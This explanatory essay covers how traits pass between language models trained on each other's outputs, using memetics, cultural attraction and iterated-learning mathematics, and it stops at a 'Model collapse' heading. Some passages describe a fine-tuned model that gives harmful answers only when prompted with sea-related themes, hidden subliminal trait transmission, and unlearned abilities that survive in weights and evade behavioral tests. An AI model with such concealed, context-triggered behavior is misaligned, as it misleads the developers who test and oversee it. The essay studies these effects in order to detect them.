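# Which Learned Behaviors Come Back When AI Models Are Retrained on Each Other's Outputs

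## What retraining on model outputs is, and what counts as a behavior coming back

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Retraining on model outputs means training such a model on text written by another model or by an earlier version of itself. Developers often do this on purpose because a good model writes training examples faster and more cheaply than people can. They also do it unintentionally because a growing share of the text on the web is model-written.

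Skills pass from model to model in this way, and so can habits such as a pet phrase, a flattering tone, or a tendency to give harmful advice. A *trait* is any measurable behavioral tendency like these. Some traits fade after a round or two of retraining, while others last for many rounds or come back after developers have tried to remove them.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and distillation

A model's behavior depends on its *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Training adjusts these weights. In *pretraining*, the first stage, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls the result a "base model." Research on retraining uses *base* more loosely, to mean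 any model used as the starting point for fine-tuning. Two models *share a base* if they start from the same weights.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts with example answers and makes similar answers more probable. Preference-based fine-tuning uses judgments about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler method that trains on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The difference between supervised and preference-based fine-tuning matters for inherited traits because a model can match an example answer, while a comparison shows only which way to change, not how far. DPO therefore includes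 a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which holds nearly 17 million numbers, the correction is the product of two thin matrices. At rank 8, these measure 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 and together hold about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% of the full matrix. A higher rank gives the correction more capacity.

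*Distillation* means training a *student* model to imitate the outputs of a *teacher*. The student can train on text the teacher has written, or on the teacher's full probabilities over the next token. For example, a teacher completing "My favorite animal is the" might give "otter" a probability of 60%, "dog" 30% and "cat" 10%. From one sampled sentence, the student would see only one of these animals, but from the probabilities it would learn how likely the teacher was to choose each. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba used both methods to train six smaller models in its Qwen3 family. The small models first trained on answers from teacher models. They then wrote their own answers and were trained to bring their token probabilities closer to those of a much larger Qwen3 model.

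### How one model's outputs reach another

Companies routinely and deliberately distill one of their own models into another, as with Qwen3. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes another case, a family of small models that Mistral distilled from its larger ones. Mistral found that a fine-tuned teacher was better than one that was only pretrained, even for the student's pretraining, especially in math and code, and that the gains lasted through the student's own preference tuning. Mistral measured skills rather than habits of tone or attitude, but the result means that a student can acquire during pretraining what its teacher learned in fine-tuning.

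Distillation also happens between companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three of its Chinese competitors (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to improve their own models. The NSA, CISA and FBI later made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The number of exchanges does not establish which of Claude's other traits those models acquired along with its skills.

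Developers also train new models on the outputs of their own earlier ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one example. The company first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems in math, coding and logic. R1-Zero solved problems well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The developers therefore sampled its solutions to thousands of problems, kept the correct and readable ones, and had a second model and human annotators rewrite them in a more conversational style. They used this text to help train an intermediate model. Correct answers from that model made up most of a set of about 600,000 reasoning examples. The developers added about 200,000 examples of other kinds and trained the final model, R1, on the combined set. They also used these 800,000 examples to distill six smaller models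 from the Qwen and Llama families. Such reuse can pass on oddities as well as skills. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes it as part of the reason the company's models kept mentioning goblins.

Model outputs on the public web end up in new models' training data without anyone choosing to put them there. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detectors of AI-written text on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected statistically for the detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text generated or edited by a model, up from near zero before 2022. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

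The share of model-written text in a training set can differ from that figure, because the figure counts in full any page that a person wrote and a model revised, and because developers filter what they collect. Model-written text is also less common on sites at the center of the web's link network (11.6% of pages) than on those at the edge (27.5%). But DeepSeek-AI did find such text in its pretraining data. It says the data for R1's base model consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The US agencies allege that DeepSeek also distilled American models on purpose to train R1. This does not directly contradict DeepSeek-AI's account, which concerns pretraining. An outsider who found an OpenAI habit in R1 could not easily tell whether it came from web pages or from deliberate distillation.

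### Restarted and continued lineages

A *lineage* is a chain of models, each trained on the outputs of the one before. Which behaviors pass down the chain depends on each model's starting point.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) built two kinds of lineage. In their supervised experiments, they fine-tuned a model on examples of a trait, such as a mystical and effusive tone, and collected its answers to questions about personal dilemmas. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, used the new model's answers to fine-tune another fresh copy, and so on. This is a *restarted lineage*, in which every generation starts from the same original model and only data passes from one generation to the next.

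In the main DPO experiments, each round continued training the model from the previous round, with that model's answers as the chosen responses and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. This is a *continued lineage*, in which each round passes on the model's weights as well as its outputs.

The distinction between restarted and continued lineages helps trace a trait to its origin. If a trait appears in the tenth generation of a restarted lineage, either the data carried it there or the base model already tended toward it. In a continued lineage, the trait may also have entered the weights in an early round and survived later training. Commercial development mixes the two designs. DeepSeek-AI restarted from the same pretrained model for each round of supervised fine-tuning, then continued from the fine-tuned weights with reinforcement learning.

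### Persistence, amplification, decay and re-emergence

An invented trait makes the possible outcomes easier to tell apart. Suppose a base model compares things to lighthouses, without being asked, in 1% of its answers, and fine-tuning raises the rate to 40%. The fine-tuned model is generation 1. Three more generations follow, each trained on the previous one's answers.

| Outcome | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
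|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 40% | 38% | 41% | 39% |
| Amplification | 40% | 52% | 67% | 85% |
| Decay | 40% | 21% | 8% | 1% |
| Re-emergence | 40% | 0% | 11% | 34% |

*Persistence* means that a trait is still present in later generations because it was never fully lost. By this definition, a trait persists if it is amplified, or if it drops by half and then holds steady. Roe and colleagues use "maintenance" for the narrower case in the first row, where the level stays roughly constant. *Amplification* is a rise above the first generation's level, and *decay* is a fall below it. In the table, decay ends at the base model's rate of 1%, with no sign of the teaching left.

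Small rises happen by chance, so a definition of amplification has to exclude them. Roe and colleagues had another model grade the strength of a trait on a scale up to 100. They count a run as amplification only if, in the fourth retraining cycle or later, the score is at least 15 points higher than that of the first model, which was deliberately taught the trait. The lighthouse lineage would need a fifth generation before this rule could apply to it.

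*Re-emergence* requires that the behavior was first removed. In the last row, a developer deletes every sentence about lighthouses from generation 1's answers before training generation 2 on them, and generation 2 scores zero. Nobody filters the data after that, and later generations mention lighthouses again. The contrast with the first row depends on a single measurement, the zero in generation 2. If the trait was still there and the test missed it, this is a case of persistence.

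### Where a trait can be removed, and what a zero means

A developer who wants to get rid of the lighthouses can work on the model's visible behavior, the training data or the weights. Instructing the model not to mention lighthouses, or fine-tuning it until it stops, changes the behavior. Filtering the text that the next student will train on changes the data. Removing the trait from the weights means leaving nothing in the network from which it could easily be rebuilt. The surest way to do that is to train a new model from scratch on clean data, which is very expensive. Success with one of these does not guarantee success with the others. An instruction doesn't change the weights, and a filter can miss data that passes on the trait, because students sometimes pick up a teacher's trait from data that have no visible connection with it, an effect known as *subliminal learning*.

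Behavioral tests can detect only the first of the three, and they can miss even that, because a trait may depend on context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a collection of recipes, 80% of them ordinary and 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked the model general questions, 100 times each, and found no harmful or malicious answers. Such answers appeared when they reworded the same questions to include sea-related themes. A remark about being bored on a road trip drew none, while the same remark about a fishing trip drew them 8.7% of the time.

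Rarity has the same effect. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can give only safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. If a trait appears in one answer out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 answers will miss it about nine times out of ten, but a service that handles a million requests a day will produce it about 100 times daily.

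A model may also show no trace of a behavior in any context, yet regain it with unusual ease. Training a model to lose a capability or behavior is called *unlearning*, and its recovery through later training is called *relearning*. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on both Korean and English text until the two behaved almost identically. When they then fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster, so its weights had retained some of its Korean in a form that comparing outputs could not reveal.

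The zero in generation 2 of the lighthouse lineage is therefore weak evidence by itself. The tester can strengthen it by also asking about coastlines, sampling many more answers, and checking whether the model relearns the habit faster than a model that never had it.

When a trait returns after it was really removed, the cause could be the new training data or the model being trained. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an example of each influence. R1-Zero tended to write "we" in its reasoning, or to avoid the first person. The developers wanted a more personal style, so they rewrote its solutions, and R1, which was trained on the rewritten text, tends to write "I". The rewriting also removed the mixture of languages from the solutions. But when DeepSeek-AI applied reinforcement learning to a smaller model built on the same cleaned data, the model drifted back into mixing languages unless it was rewarded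 for keeping to one. DeepSeek-AI suspects that R1-Zero mixed languages because its base model was pretrained mostly on Chinese and English text. If the smaller model had a similar leaning, cleaning the teacher's text would not have removed it.

A trait might last because each student copies its parent faithfully, or because students of a certain kind tend to develop the same behavior whatever their parents did. Which traits return, and does that depend on the parent or the student?

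## Faithful copying and attraction as explanations of lasting traits

Researchers who study human culture have long debated a similar question about why traditions last. A folktale can last for centuries even though every teller changes it a little. One explanation is that people copy the tale accurately enough for it to survive, much as genes survive through copying. The other is that people copy badly but tend to change the tale in similar ways, so their versions keep returning to a familiar form. The two theories lead to different predictions about which traits will last when AI models are trained on each other's outputs.

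### Memes and the need for accurate copies

The biologist Richard Dawkins put forward the copying theory in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which introduced the word *meme* for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation, such as a tune or a catchphrase. According to the anthropologist Robert Aunger, Dawkins wanted a second example of a *replicator* to show that Darwinian evolution does not require genes, and was not trying to found a new field. A successful replicator's copies are accurate (fidelity), numerous (fecundity) and durable enough to be copied themselves (longevity). A chatbot's pet phrase could easily have fecundity and longevity, because a popular model writes millions of answers and some of them stay online for years, but the phrase's fidelity depends on how student models learn.

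Selection needs fidelity because small advantages have to accumulate. If one version of a tale spreads slightly better than another, it will gradually take over, but only if listeners retell that version and not some garbled form of it. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, show how quickly errors can undo the process. Suppose there are two variants, A and B, and each turns into the other with probability *u* when someone learns it. If a share *q* of the population has A, the share in the next generation is

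*q′* = (1 − 2*u*)*q* + *u*.

For genes, *u* is about one in a million, so a population with 80% A would still have 79.9% after a thousand generations. If *u* is 0.2, the share falls from 80% to 68%, 61%, 56% and 54% over four generations, and the population is soon close to an even mixture. Only very strong selection could preserve an advantage at that error rate.

A replicator can succeed without being useful to anyone. Susan Blackmore, a psychologist who defends the theory of memes, stresses this point about memes in *Gene and Meme*. One example is the persecution of witches, which kept spreading although it killed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people. If traits of language models are replicators, a habit that neither users nor developers want could spread simply because student models copy it well.

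### Attraction

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that people copy culture accurately enough for selection to explain its stability. His alternative, set out in *Explaining Culture* (1996), is now known as cultural attraction theory. In this theory, learners construct their own versions of what they observe, drawing on what they already know and want. If many learners change what they observe in the same direction, their versions will cluster around certain points, which Sperber called *attractors*. He says of an attractor that "it does not physically 'attract' anything" (quoted in Buskell 2017, *What are cultural attractors?*). The term only describes the clustering, so something else has to explain why the changes go in that direction.

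*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. A student taking notes will probably write the word correctly without thinking about it. If students only copied, the misspelling would pass into their notes and on to anyone who borrowed them. Instead, the correct spelling re-emerges although it was missing from the text they were copying, in the same sense that the lighthouses re-emerged after a developer had deleted them from the training data.

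They also work through a numerical example, the pronunciation of "data" in a community that has just borrowed the word from Latin. At first almost everyone says "dar-ta", and "day-ta" has a share of only 0.1%. At each step, every use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one. But each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", which fits the sounds of English better, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". The share of "day-ta" rises to 86% within 40 steps and stays there. Both pronunciations reproduce themselves equally well, so the whole change happens because "dar-ta" turns into "day-ta" more often than the reverse. Any starting proportions would lead to the same final mixture.

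Claidière and colleagues divide the causes of such changes, or *factors of attraction*, into psychological and ecological ones. Human color vision is a psychological factor. A child who learns the word "red" from imperfect samples still ends up with nearly the same typical red as everyone else, because people see colors alike. Color vision doesn't guide learners to a shared meaning of "crimson" in this way, so its meaning varies more from person to person and from language to language. Ecological factors are part of the learners' surroundings. Shamanism, for instance, spreads more easily where hallucinogenic plants grow and people already use them.

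### Sperber's three conditions

A close resemblance between parent and child is not enough to show that the child copied. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), Sperber argued that very similar items can follow one another in a causal chain without any memetic inheritance. For B to be a replication of A, three conditions must hold:

1. A, together with background conditions, must cause B.
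2. B must resemble A in the relevant respects.
3. The process that produces B must get the information that makes B resemble A from A itself.

Contagious laughter meets the first two conditions: one person's laugh makes another person laugh, and the two laughs sound alike. But the second person already knew how to laugh. Claidière and colleagues say that in such cases the first laugh acts as a trigger, not as a model. If the first person snorts at the end of each laugh, the listener will usually laugh without the snort. But if someone hums a tune with a wrong note, a listener who doesn't know the tune will probably learn the wrong note too.

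The snort and the wrong note suggest that we can test the third condition by changing some detail of the parent and seeing whether the child changes with it. Suppose a teacher model writes cheerful answers and its student becomes cheerful. The teacher caused the change and the two models resemble each other, but the student may have already learned a cheerful style in pretraining and needed only a few examples to bring it out. Copying would be more likely if the student also picked up the teacher's odd habits, such as being cheerful about everything except the weather.

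Many traits are probably part copied and part reconstructed. A child learning the word "dog" can imitate its sound but not its meaning. The child has to work out from a few cases that the word covers terriers and spaniels but not cats. A student model might similarly copy the word "lighthouse" from its training data but work out for itself which kinds of question to use it for.

Sperber demanded evidence that cultural items inherit all or nearly all their relevant properties from the items they replicate. *More Memetic Misunderstandings*, which defends memetics, replies that complete copying is quite common, for example when someone copies out a passage of text. This reply is stronger for language models than for people. As Claidière and colleagues point out, people usually imitate for some further purpose, and an experienced cook will adapt a new recipe to taste from the start. In supervised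 fine-tuning, imitation is the whole purpose, and training raises the probability of the teacher's exact tokens, including any misspelled ones.

Still, a student can copy text faithfully without copying the trait behind it. It has to answer questions that were not in its training data, and the data don't settle how it should answer them. Its prior (what it tended to produce before training) can then shape those answers. The less data the student has seen, the more the data usually leave unsettled.

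### Whether lasting culture needs replicators

Henrich and Boyd use mathematical models to show that selection can be important even if people copy badly and attractors are strong.

In one model of copying errors, each learner observes ten people, misreads each of them 20% of the time, and adopts whichever variant seems more common. If everyone in the population has A, about 98% of the next generation will have it too, because a learner rarely misreads most of the ten. Individual observations are wrong 20% of the time, but only about 2% of learners end up with the wrong variant. A model trained on web text from many other models might preserve a common habit in this way, if it favors what most of them do. This mechanism doesn't apply to a lineage with one teacher per generation, because there is no majority of teachers to follow.

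Another of their models concerns attractors, and it matters more for lineages. Each person has a belief about the Moon, a number between 0 (the Moon is a conscious being) and 1 (it is a big rock). Intermediate beliefs are possible but hard to think. In the simulation, a learner who observes a belief below 0.6 infers one that is halfway between it and 0, and a learner who observes a belief above 0.6 infers one halfway between it and 1. People also have a slight preference for learning from those with higher numbers. The intermediate beliefs soon disappear. From then on, learners whose models are near 0 end up near 0, and those whose models are near 1 end up near 1, just as if they had copied faithfully. The share *p* of people near 1 then changes by approximately

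Δ*p* = *p*(*w*₁ − *w*)/*w*,

where *w*₁ is the average chance that learners choose someone in that group as a model and *w* is the average for the whole population. This is the standard equation for competition between replicators. The slight preference for higher numbers decides the outcome, and eventually everyone thinks that the Moon is a rock.

So a trait can depend on the parent even when attraction is strong, because the parent determines which attractor the learner moves toward. For example, if pretraining has already given a student both a formal and a chatty style, a teacher's data might tip it into one of them. The student would take only enough information from the teacher to choose between the two, and the details of the style would come from its own pretraining.

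Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, object that this model makes attraction deterministic, so a learner who copies someone near 0 can never end up near 1. If attraction is only probabilistic, as Sperber had proposed, some learners will cross over, and both attraction and selection affect the final result. Buskell describes Claidière and Sperber's own model, in which each new generation learns how many cigarettes to smoke a day, from 0 to 30. Learners tend to drift toward 5 or 25 but prefer to learn from people who smoke 10. Without that preference, the population clusters around 5 and 25. With a moderate preference, it clusters at 10 as well as near 5 and 25, and with a very strong one, nearly everyone is close to 10.

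Acerbi and de Courson (2025), in *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture*, modeled learners who follow the majority or imitate prestigious people, whatever those people happen to do, but who also have a slight, unchanging preference for one trait. In three of the four cases, this preference determined where the population ended up, however weak it was. Imitating prestigious people even made the preferred trait take over faster.

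The exception is a choice between two options by learners who follow the majority. If *p* is the share with the preferred option and *α* is the strength of the preference, then with the strongest conformity the next generation's share is

*p′* = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) + *α*(1 − *p*).

The middle term increases whichever option is more common. When *α* is above 1/8, the preferred option takes over from any starting point. When *α* is 0.05, it takes over only if it starts above about 44%, and otherwise settles at about 6%. Two populations with identical preferences can therefore remain different indefinitely.

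In both Henrich and Boyd's model and Acerbi and de Courson's, a weak influence determines the outcome because it always pushes the same way, though that influence is selection in the first and individual preference in the second. The strong attractors in the Moon model are at opposite ends, and the social influences that Acerbi and de Courson studied favor no particular trait. A weak attraction can take many generations to show. If each learner moves 1% of the remaining distance to a preferred value, it takes about 69 generations to cover half the distance, and ten generations cover less than a tenth. Researchers who study lineages of ten models could easily mistake such a weak attraction for faithful copying.

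### What "attractor" means

Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, see the two schools as differing only in focus. They place cultural traits on a continuum from faithful copying to reconstruction. Parents usually choose an existing baby name and leave it unchanged, so selection among faithful copies explains which names become popular. Cinderella is nearer the other end, because narrators rarely repeat the story word for word. They keep reconstructing the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother, perhaps because these are especially memorable. Experiments are needed to determine where a given trait belongs on the continuum.

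Morin (2016) argues in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* that culture depends less on imitation than on abilities such as argument and selective trust, whose function may not be to copy anything faithfully.

Part of the disagreement is over what "attraction" means. Claidière and colleagues define it so broadly that it includes selection, and even perfect replication, as special cases. Acerbi and Mesoudi call this the *extended* notion and prefer a *narrow* one, which covers only changes that learners make as they reconstruct what they have learned. Only the narrow notion is an alternative to faithful copying as an explanation, because the extended one applies to any trait that becomes more common.

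Buskell finds four meanings of "attractor" in the literature: a pattern in how individuals change what they learn, a point around which variants cluster, a variant that becomes more common, and an equilibrium at which a population settles. A trait can fit one meaning without fitting another. In the smoking model, people may cluster at 10 cigarettes a day even though no learner tends to drift toward 10. Similarly, if a developer keeps only the politest answers in every round of training, a lineage may become very polite although none of its models would have drifted that way without this selection. For language models, it is therefore useful to call a behavior an attractor if learners drift toward it from many starting points, and to treat the reason for the drift as a separate question.

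### Four causes of a trait in a later generation

Suppose the fifth model in a lineage compares things to lighthouses. Combining the two theories with how developers train models gives four possible causes.

The fifth model may have *copied the trait from the data*, learning to mention lighthouses from the fourth model's answers. This is replication in Sperber's sense if details of the fourth model's habit also passed to the fifth.

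The trait may have *regrown from the prior*, meaning that the base model already had some tendency to mention lighthouses, and the training data either triggered that tendency or did too little to suppress it. This corresponds to the psychological factors of attraction.

The habit may be *left over in inherited weights* if an earlier model in the lineage learned it, later training hid it without erasing it, and the fifth model started from those weights. Human culture has no close equivalent. As Claidière and colleagues note, a folktale has no germline connecting the versions in different people's heads, so each listener has to build a new one from what the teller says. A restarted lineage works like the folktale, while a continued lineage is more like one person who goes on learning.

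Finally, *the same reward or filter* may have produced the trait again. If the people who rate answers like vivid comparisons, training may reward lighthouse comparisons in every generation, whether or not the previous model used them. Buskell describes a human parallel, taken from Morin: China's Qing dynasty ordered men to wear a braid on pain of death, so they had reason to keep wearing it even if they didn't find it memorable or natural.

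Everything in a student's starting weights affects what it does before it sees new data, so in a continued lineage, the student's prior strictly includes leftovers from earlier rounds. To separate the effects of the prior from those of leftovers, we can count only the original base model's tendencies as the prior and treat anything learned later in the lineage as a leftover. The base model may itself have copied its tendencies from other models during pretraining, as DeepSeek's could have done from web pages containing OpenAI's answers.

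### Four tests

Four changes to an experiment can help distinguish these causes. The experimenter can start several lineages from different *seeds*, which here means the behaviors taught to the first model, not random number seeds. One lineage might begin with a lighthouse habit, another with a windmill habit, and another with no special habit. The experimenter can also delete the trait from the data before training the next student, restart that student from a fresh copy of the base model, or switch to a different base model. Only one thing should change at a time, so any reward or filter should stay in place throughout.

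The theories do not come with ready-made predictions for language models, but these follow from the four causes:

| Cause of the trait | Different seeds | Trait deleted from data | Fresh weights | Different base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the data | Lineages stay different | Disappears | Remains | Remains, if the new base can learn it |
| Regrown from the prior | Lineages become alike | Returns | Returns | Changes or disappears, unless the new base has the same tendency |
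| Left over in inherited weights | Lineages stay different | Remains or returns | Disappears | Disappears |
| Produced by the same reward or filter | Lineages become alike | Returns | Returns | Usually returns |

Each row of the table is different, but no single test separates all four causes. A trait that returns after deletion could come from the prior, the old weights or the reward. Starting from fresh weights rules out the old weights, and using a different base model then helps to separate the prior from the reward.

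Deletion is also hard to do completely. Because of subliminal learning, a filter that removes every mention of a lighthouse may leave in place the data that transmit the habit. The habit will then survive deletion and appear to be left over in the model's weights. Training a fresh copy of the base on the filtered data can reveal this mistake. If the fresh copy also acquires the habit, and a copy trained on similar data from an unaffected teacher does not, the filtered data still transmit it. Testing on a different base can also mislead, because if only models related to the teacher can pick up the hidden signal, changing the base will remove a trait that was copied.

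The results of the seed test depend on the choice of seeds. The Moon model implies that lineages can stay different even under strong attraction if there is more than one attractor. The experimenter should therefore also vary small details, such as by teaching one model to mention red lighthouses and another to mention white ones. If later generations keep the color, they are copying it. If they all keep the lighthouses but lose the colors, they may be reconstructing the habit from a general idea that the teacher only had to trigger.

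Most real traits probably have more than one cause, so it is better to measure how closely students follow their parents than to classify each trait as copied or not. Suppose the first models in two lineages mention lighthouses in 90% and 30% of answers, and each student moves a fifth of the way from its parent's rate to the 10% rate its prior favors. The second generation has rates of 74% and 26%, which looks like copying with a little decay. By the eleventh generation, the rates are about 19% and 12%, and most of what the first models were taught is gone.

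When mixed languages returned at DeepSeek, the smaller model built on cleaned data could not have inherited R1-Zero's weights, because the two models were different sizes. The most likely causes are therefore the prior and the reward. DeepSeek-AI suspected the Chinese and English pretraining text, which points to the prior, but rewarding correct answers might also encourage mixing if it sometimes helps a model solve problems. Applying the same reward to base models pretrained on different proportions of the two languages would help to decide. If the amount of mixing followed those proportions, the prior would be the better explanation. Both may be necessary, because a reward can only strengthen a behavior that the model already produces occasionally.

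## Mathematical models of repeated learning

Linguists faced a similar problem in explaining why all human languages share certain features. People learn a language from others who also learned it, so even a slight tendency in how people learn could reshape the language over many generations. In 2001 the linguist Simon Kirby introduced a simple model of this process, called *iterated learning*. A learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses that hypothesis to produce new data for the next learner. A restarted lineage of language models fits this description.

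### Chains of Bayesian learners

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if its learners follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. Each learner starts with a prior, *P*(*h*), which gives the probability of every hypothesis *h* before any data arrive. After seeing data *d*, the learner has new probabilities, the *posterior*:

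*P*(*h*|*d*) = *P*(*d*|*h*)*P*(*h*)/*P*(*d*).

Here *P*(*d*|*h*) is the probability that a speaker with hypothesis *h* would produce *d*, and *P*(*d*) is the average of that probability over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The learner must then choose one hypothesis. A learner who *samples* chooses each hypothesis with its posterior probability, so they choose a hypothesis that seems 70% likely 70% of the time.

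Griffiths and Kalish proved that, in a chain of samplers, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard. More data per generation slows the convergence but doesn't change the final distribution.

The proof is short. Suppose a teacher's hypothesis comes from the prior. The teacher's data then have probability *P*(*d*), and a student who sees *d* adopts *h* with probability *P*(*h*|*d*). Adding up over all possible data, the student adopts *h* with probability

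Σ *P*(*h*|*d*)*P*(*d*) = Σ *P*(*d*|*h*)*P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*).

The first step uses Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under *h* add up to 1. So once the learners' hypotheses follow the prior, they continue to. A standard theorem about chains in which each step depends only on the one before guarantees convergence to the prior from any starting point. It requires that learners can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other and do not alternate in a fixed cycle. Intuitively, the prior prevails because it influences every generation directly, while the first learner's data enter the chain only once.

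The proportions of languages match the prior only across many chains, or over a very long run of a single chain. If learners see a lot of data, a chain can keep the same language for many generations before it switches.

The prior also need not be innate. Griffiths and Kalish use the term for everything that affects how easily a learner adopts a hypothesis, including memory limits and knowledge of other subjects. For a language model, it would include the effects of architecture and pretraining.

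### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

Some learners may always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability instead of sampling. Griffiths and Kalish compare these maximizers with samplers in an example with two languages, A and B. Each language has one word, "Gavagai!", which its speakers shout at some objects. Suppose the languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and the prior probability of language A is 60%. Each learner sees how one speaker responds to one object.

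If the first speaker uses language B, the next three samplers speak A with probabilities of 36%, 50% and 56%, and the probability then approaches 60%. In a chain of maximizers, the probability of A approaches about 95%. The difference comes from objects on which the languages agree, which give no evidence for either one. A learner who sees such an object chooses A 60% of the time if it is a sampler and always if it is a maximizer. Any prior for A between 50% and 95% would lead to the same result for maximizers, so an observer could not tell from the outcome whether their preference for A was weak or strong.

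Maximizers don't always exaggerate the prior. If the languages agree about only 5% of objects and the prior for A is 90%, the same formula gives A a long-run share of about 67%. Because the languages overlap so little, nearly every observation shows which one the teacher speaks. Learners therefore switch languages mostly because of speakers' mistakes, which can move them away from A as well as toward it.

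The amount of data also affects which languages maximizers end up with. Griffiths and Kalish simulated 260 small languages, a few of them *compositional* (built from reusable parts) and the rest arbitrary. The prior gave each group half of the probability. Maximizers who saw only one or two examples, with a 5% error rate, always ended up with compositional languages. Arbitrary languages appeared once learners saw three examples, which were enough to outweigh the prior. Among samplers, each group's long-run share matched its prior probability however much data they saw.

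### How a trait fades and returns

For a trait such as lighthouse comparisons, the learner estimates a rate instead of choosing between languages. *The evolution of frequency distributions* (Reali and Griffiths, 2009) models this kind of learning with a *beta* prior. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior acts roughly as if the learner had already seen *a* answers with the trait and *b* without it. If the learner then sees *n* answers, *x* of them with the trait, its average estimate of the rate is (*x* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*).

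A parent with rate *r* produces *nr* such answers on average, so the child's expected rate is

*r*′ = *wr* + (1 − *w*)*m*,

where *w* = *n*/(*n* + *a* + *b*) is the weight of the parent's data and *m* = *a*/(*a* + *b*) is the rate that the prior favors. After *t* generations, the expected rate is *m* + *w*ᵗ(*r*₀ − *m*), where *r*₀ is the starting rate.

Suppose the prior favors a rate of 5% and is worth ten examples (*a* = 0.5 and *b* = 9.5). The amount of data per generation then makes a large difference:

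| | 90 examples (*w* = 0.90) | 990 examples (*w* = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Trait starts at 60%: rate after ten generations | 24% | 55% |
| Trait deleted to 0%: rate after ten generations | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Generations to cover half the distance to 5% | about 7 | about 69 |
| Expected rate in the long run | 5% | 5% |

The learners in the two columns have the same prior, but ten generations look like faithful copying with 990 examples and like attraction with 90. In this model, copying and attraction are therefore two ends of one scale, measured by *w*. As *w* falls from near 1 to near 0, the child's rate goes from depending almost entirely on the parent's rate to depending almost entirely on the prior.

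A deleted trait can return only to the level the prior favors, which is 5% here. If a developer deletes a habit and it later returns to 60%, a 5% prior cannot be the whole explanation. Because the return is slow, a developer who checked the lineage ten generations after the deletion, with 990 examples, would find the habit in one answer out of 200 and could easily conclude that it was gone for good.

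These are averages over many lineages, and individual lineages can differ widely. If the learners sample, in the long run about a third of lineages will show the trait in less than 1% of answers, and about 4% will show it in more than 20%. Averages can even hide an attractor. Reali and Griffiths consider learners who expect one of two competing words to dominate but have no preference between them. The average share of each word stays at 50%, yet in most lineages one word almost disappears.

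Experiments with people support the theory. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had chains of participants learn mathematical functions from one another, and the results converged to the participants' biases, as predicted. Reali and Griffiths ran three experiments on learning names for objects, in which a single generation showed no clear preference for using names consistently, but the preference became obvious after the names had been passed on for a few generations. Testing only one student model could miss a weak prior in the same way.

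### Chance and genetic drift

*Words as alleles* (Reali and Griffiths, 2010) proved that this kind of learning is equivalent to the Wright-Fisher model of genetic drift with mutation, a standard model in population genetics. In that model, each generation's genes are a random sample of the previous generation's, so each variant's share rises and falls by chance. Mutation occasionally turns one variant into another.

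In a lineage, the random sample is the *n* answers the student trains on, and the prior acts as mutation. With 90 examples and the prior above, it is as if 9.5% of the answers with a lighthouse lost it in each generation and 0.5% of the others gained one. With 990 examples, both rates are ten times lower. If *a* were 0, no answer would gain a lighthouse, so a lineage that lost the habit could not recover it.

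Without any prior (*a* = *b* = 0), each student adopts the rate it sees, so a trait that starts at 60% stays at 60% on average across lineages. Within a single lineage, the rate drifts by chance because each student sees only a limited sample. A student that happens to see 57 lighthouse answers out of 90 will pass on a rate of 63%, which becomes the next student's expected rate. Eventually every lineage reaches either 100% (with a probability of 60%) or 0% and stays there.

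### Model collapse

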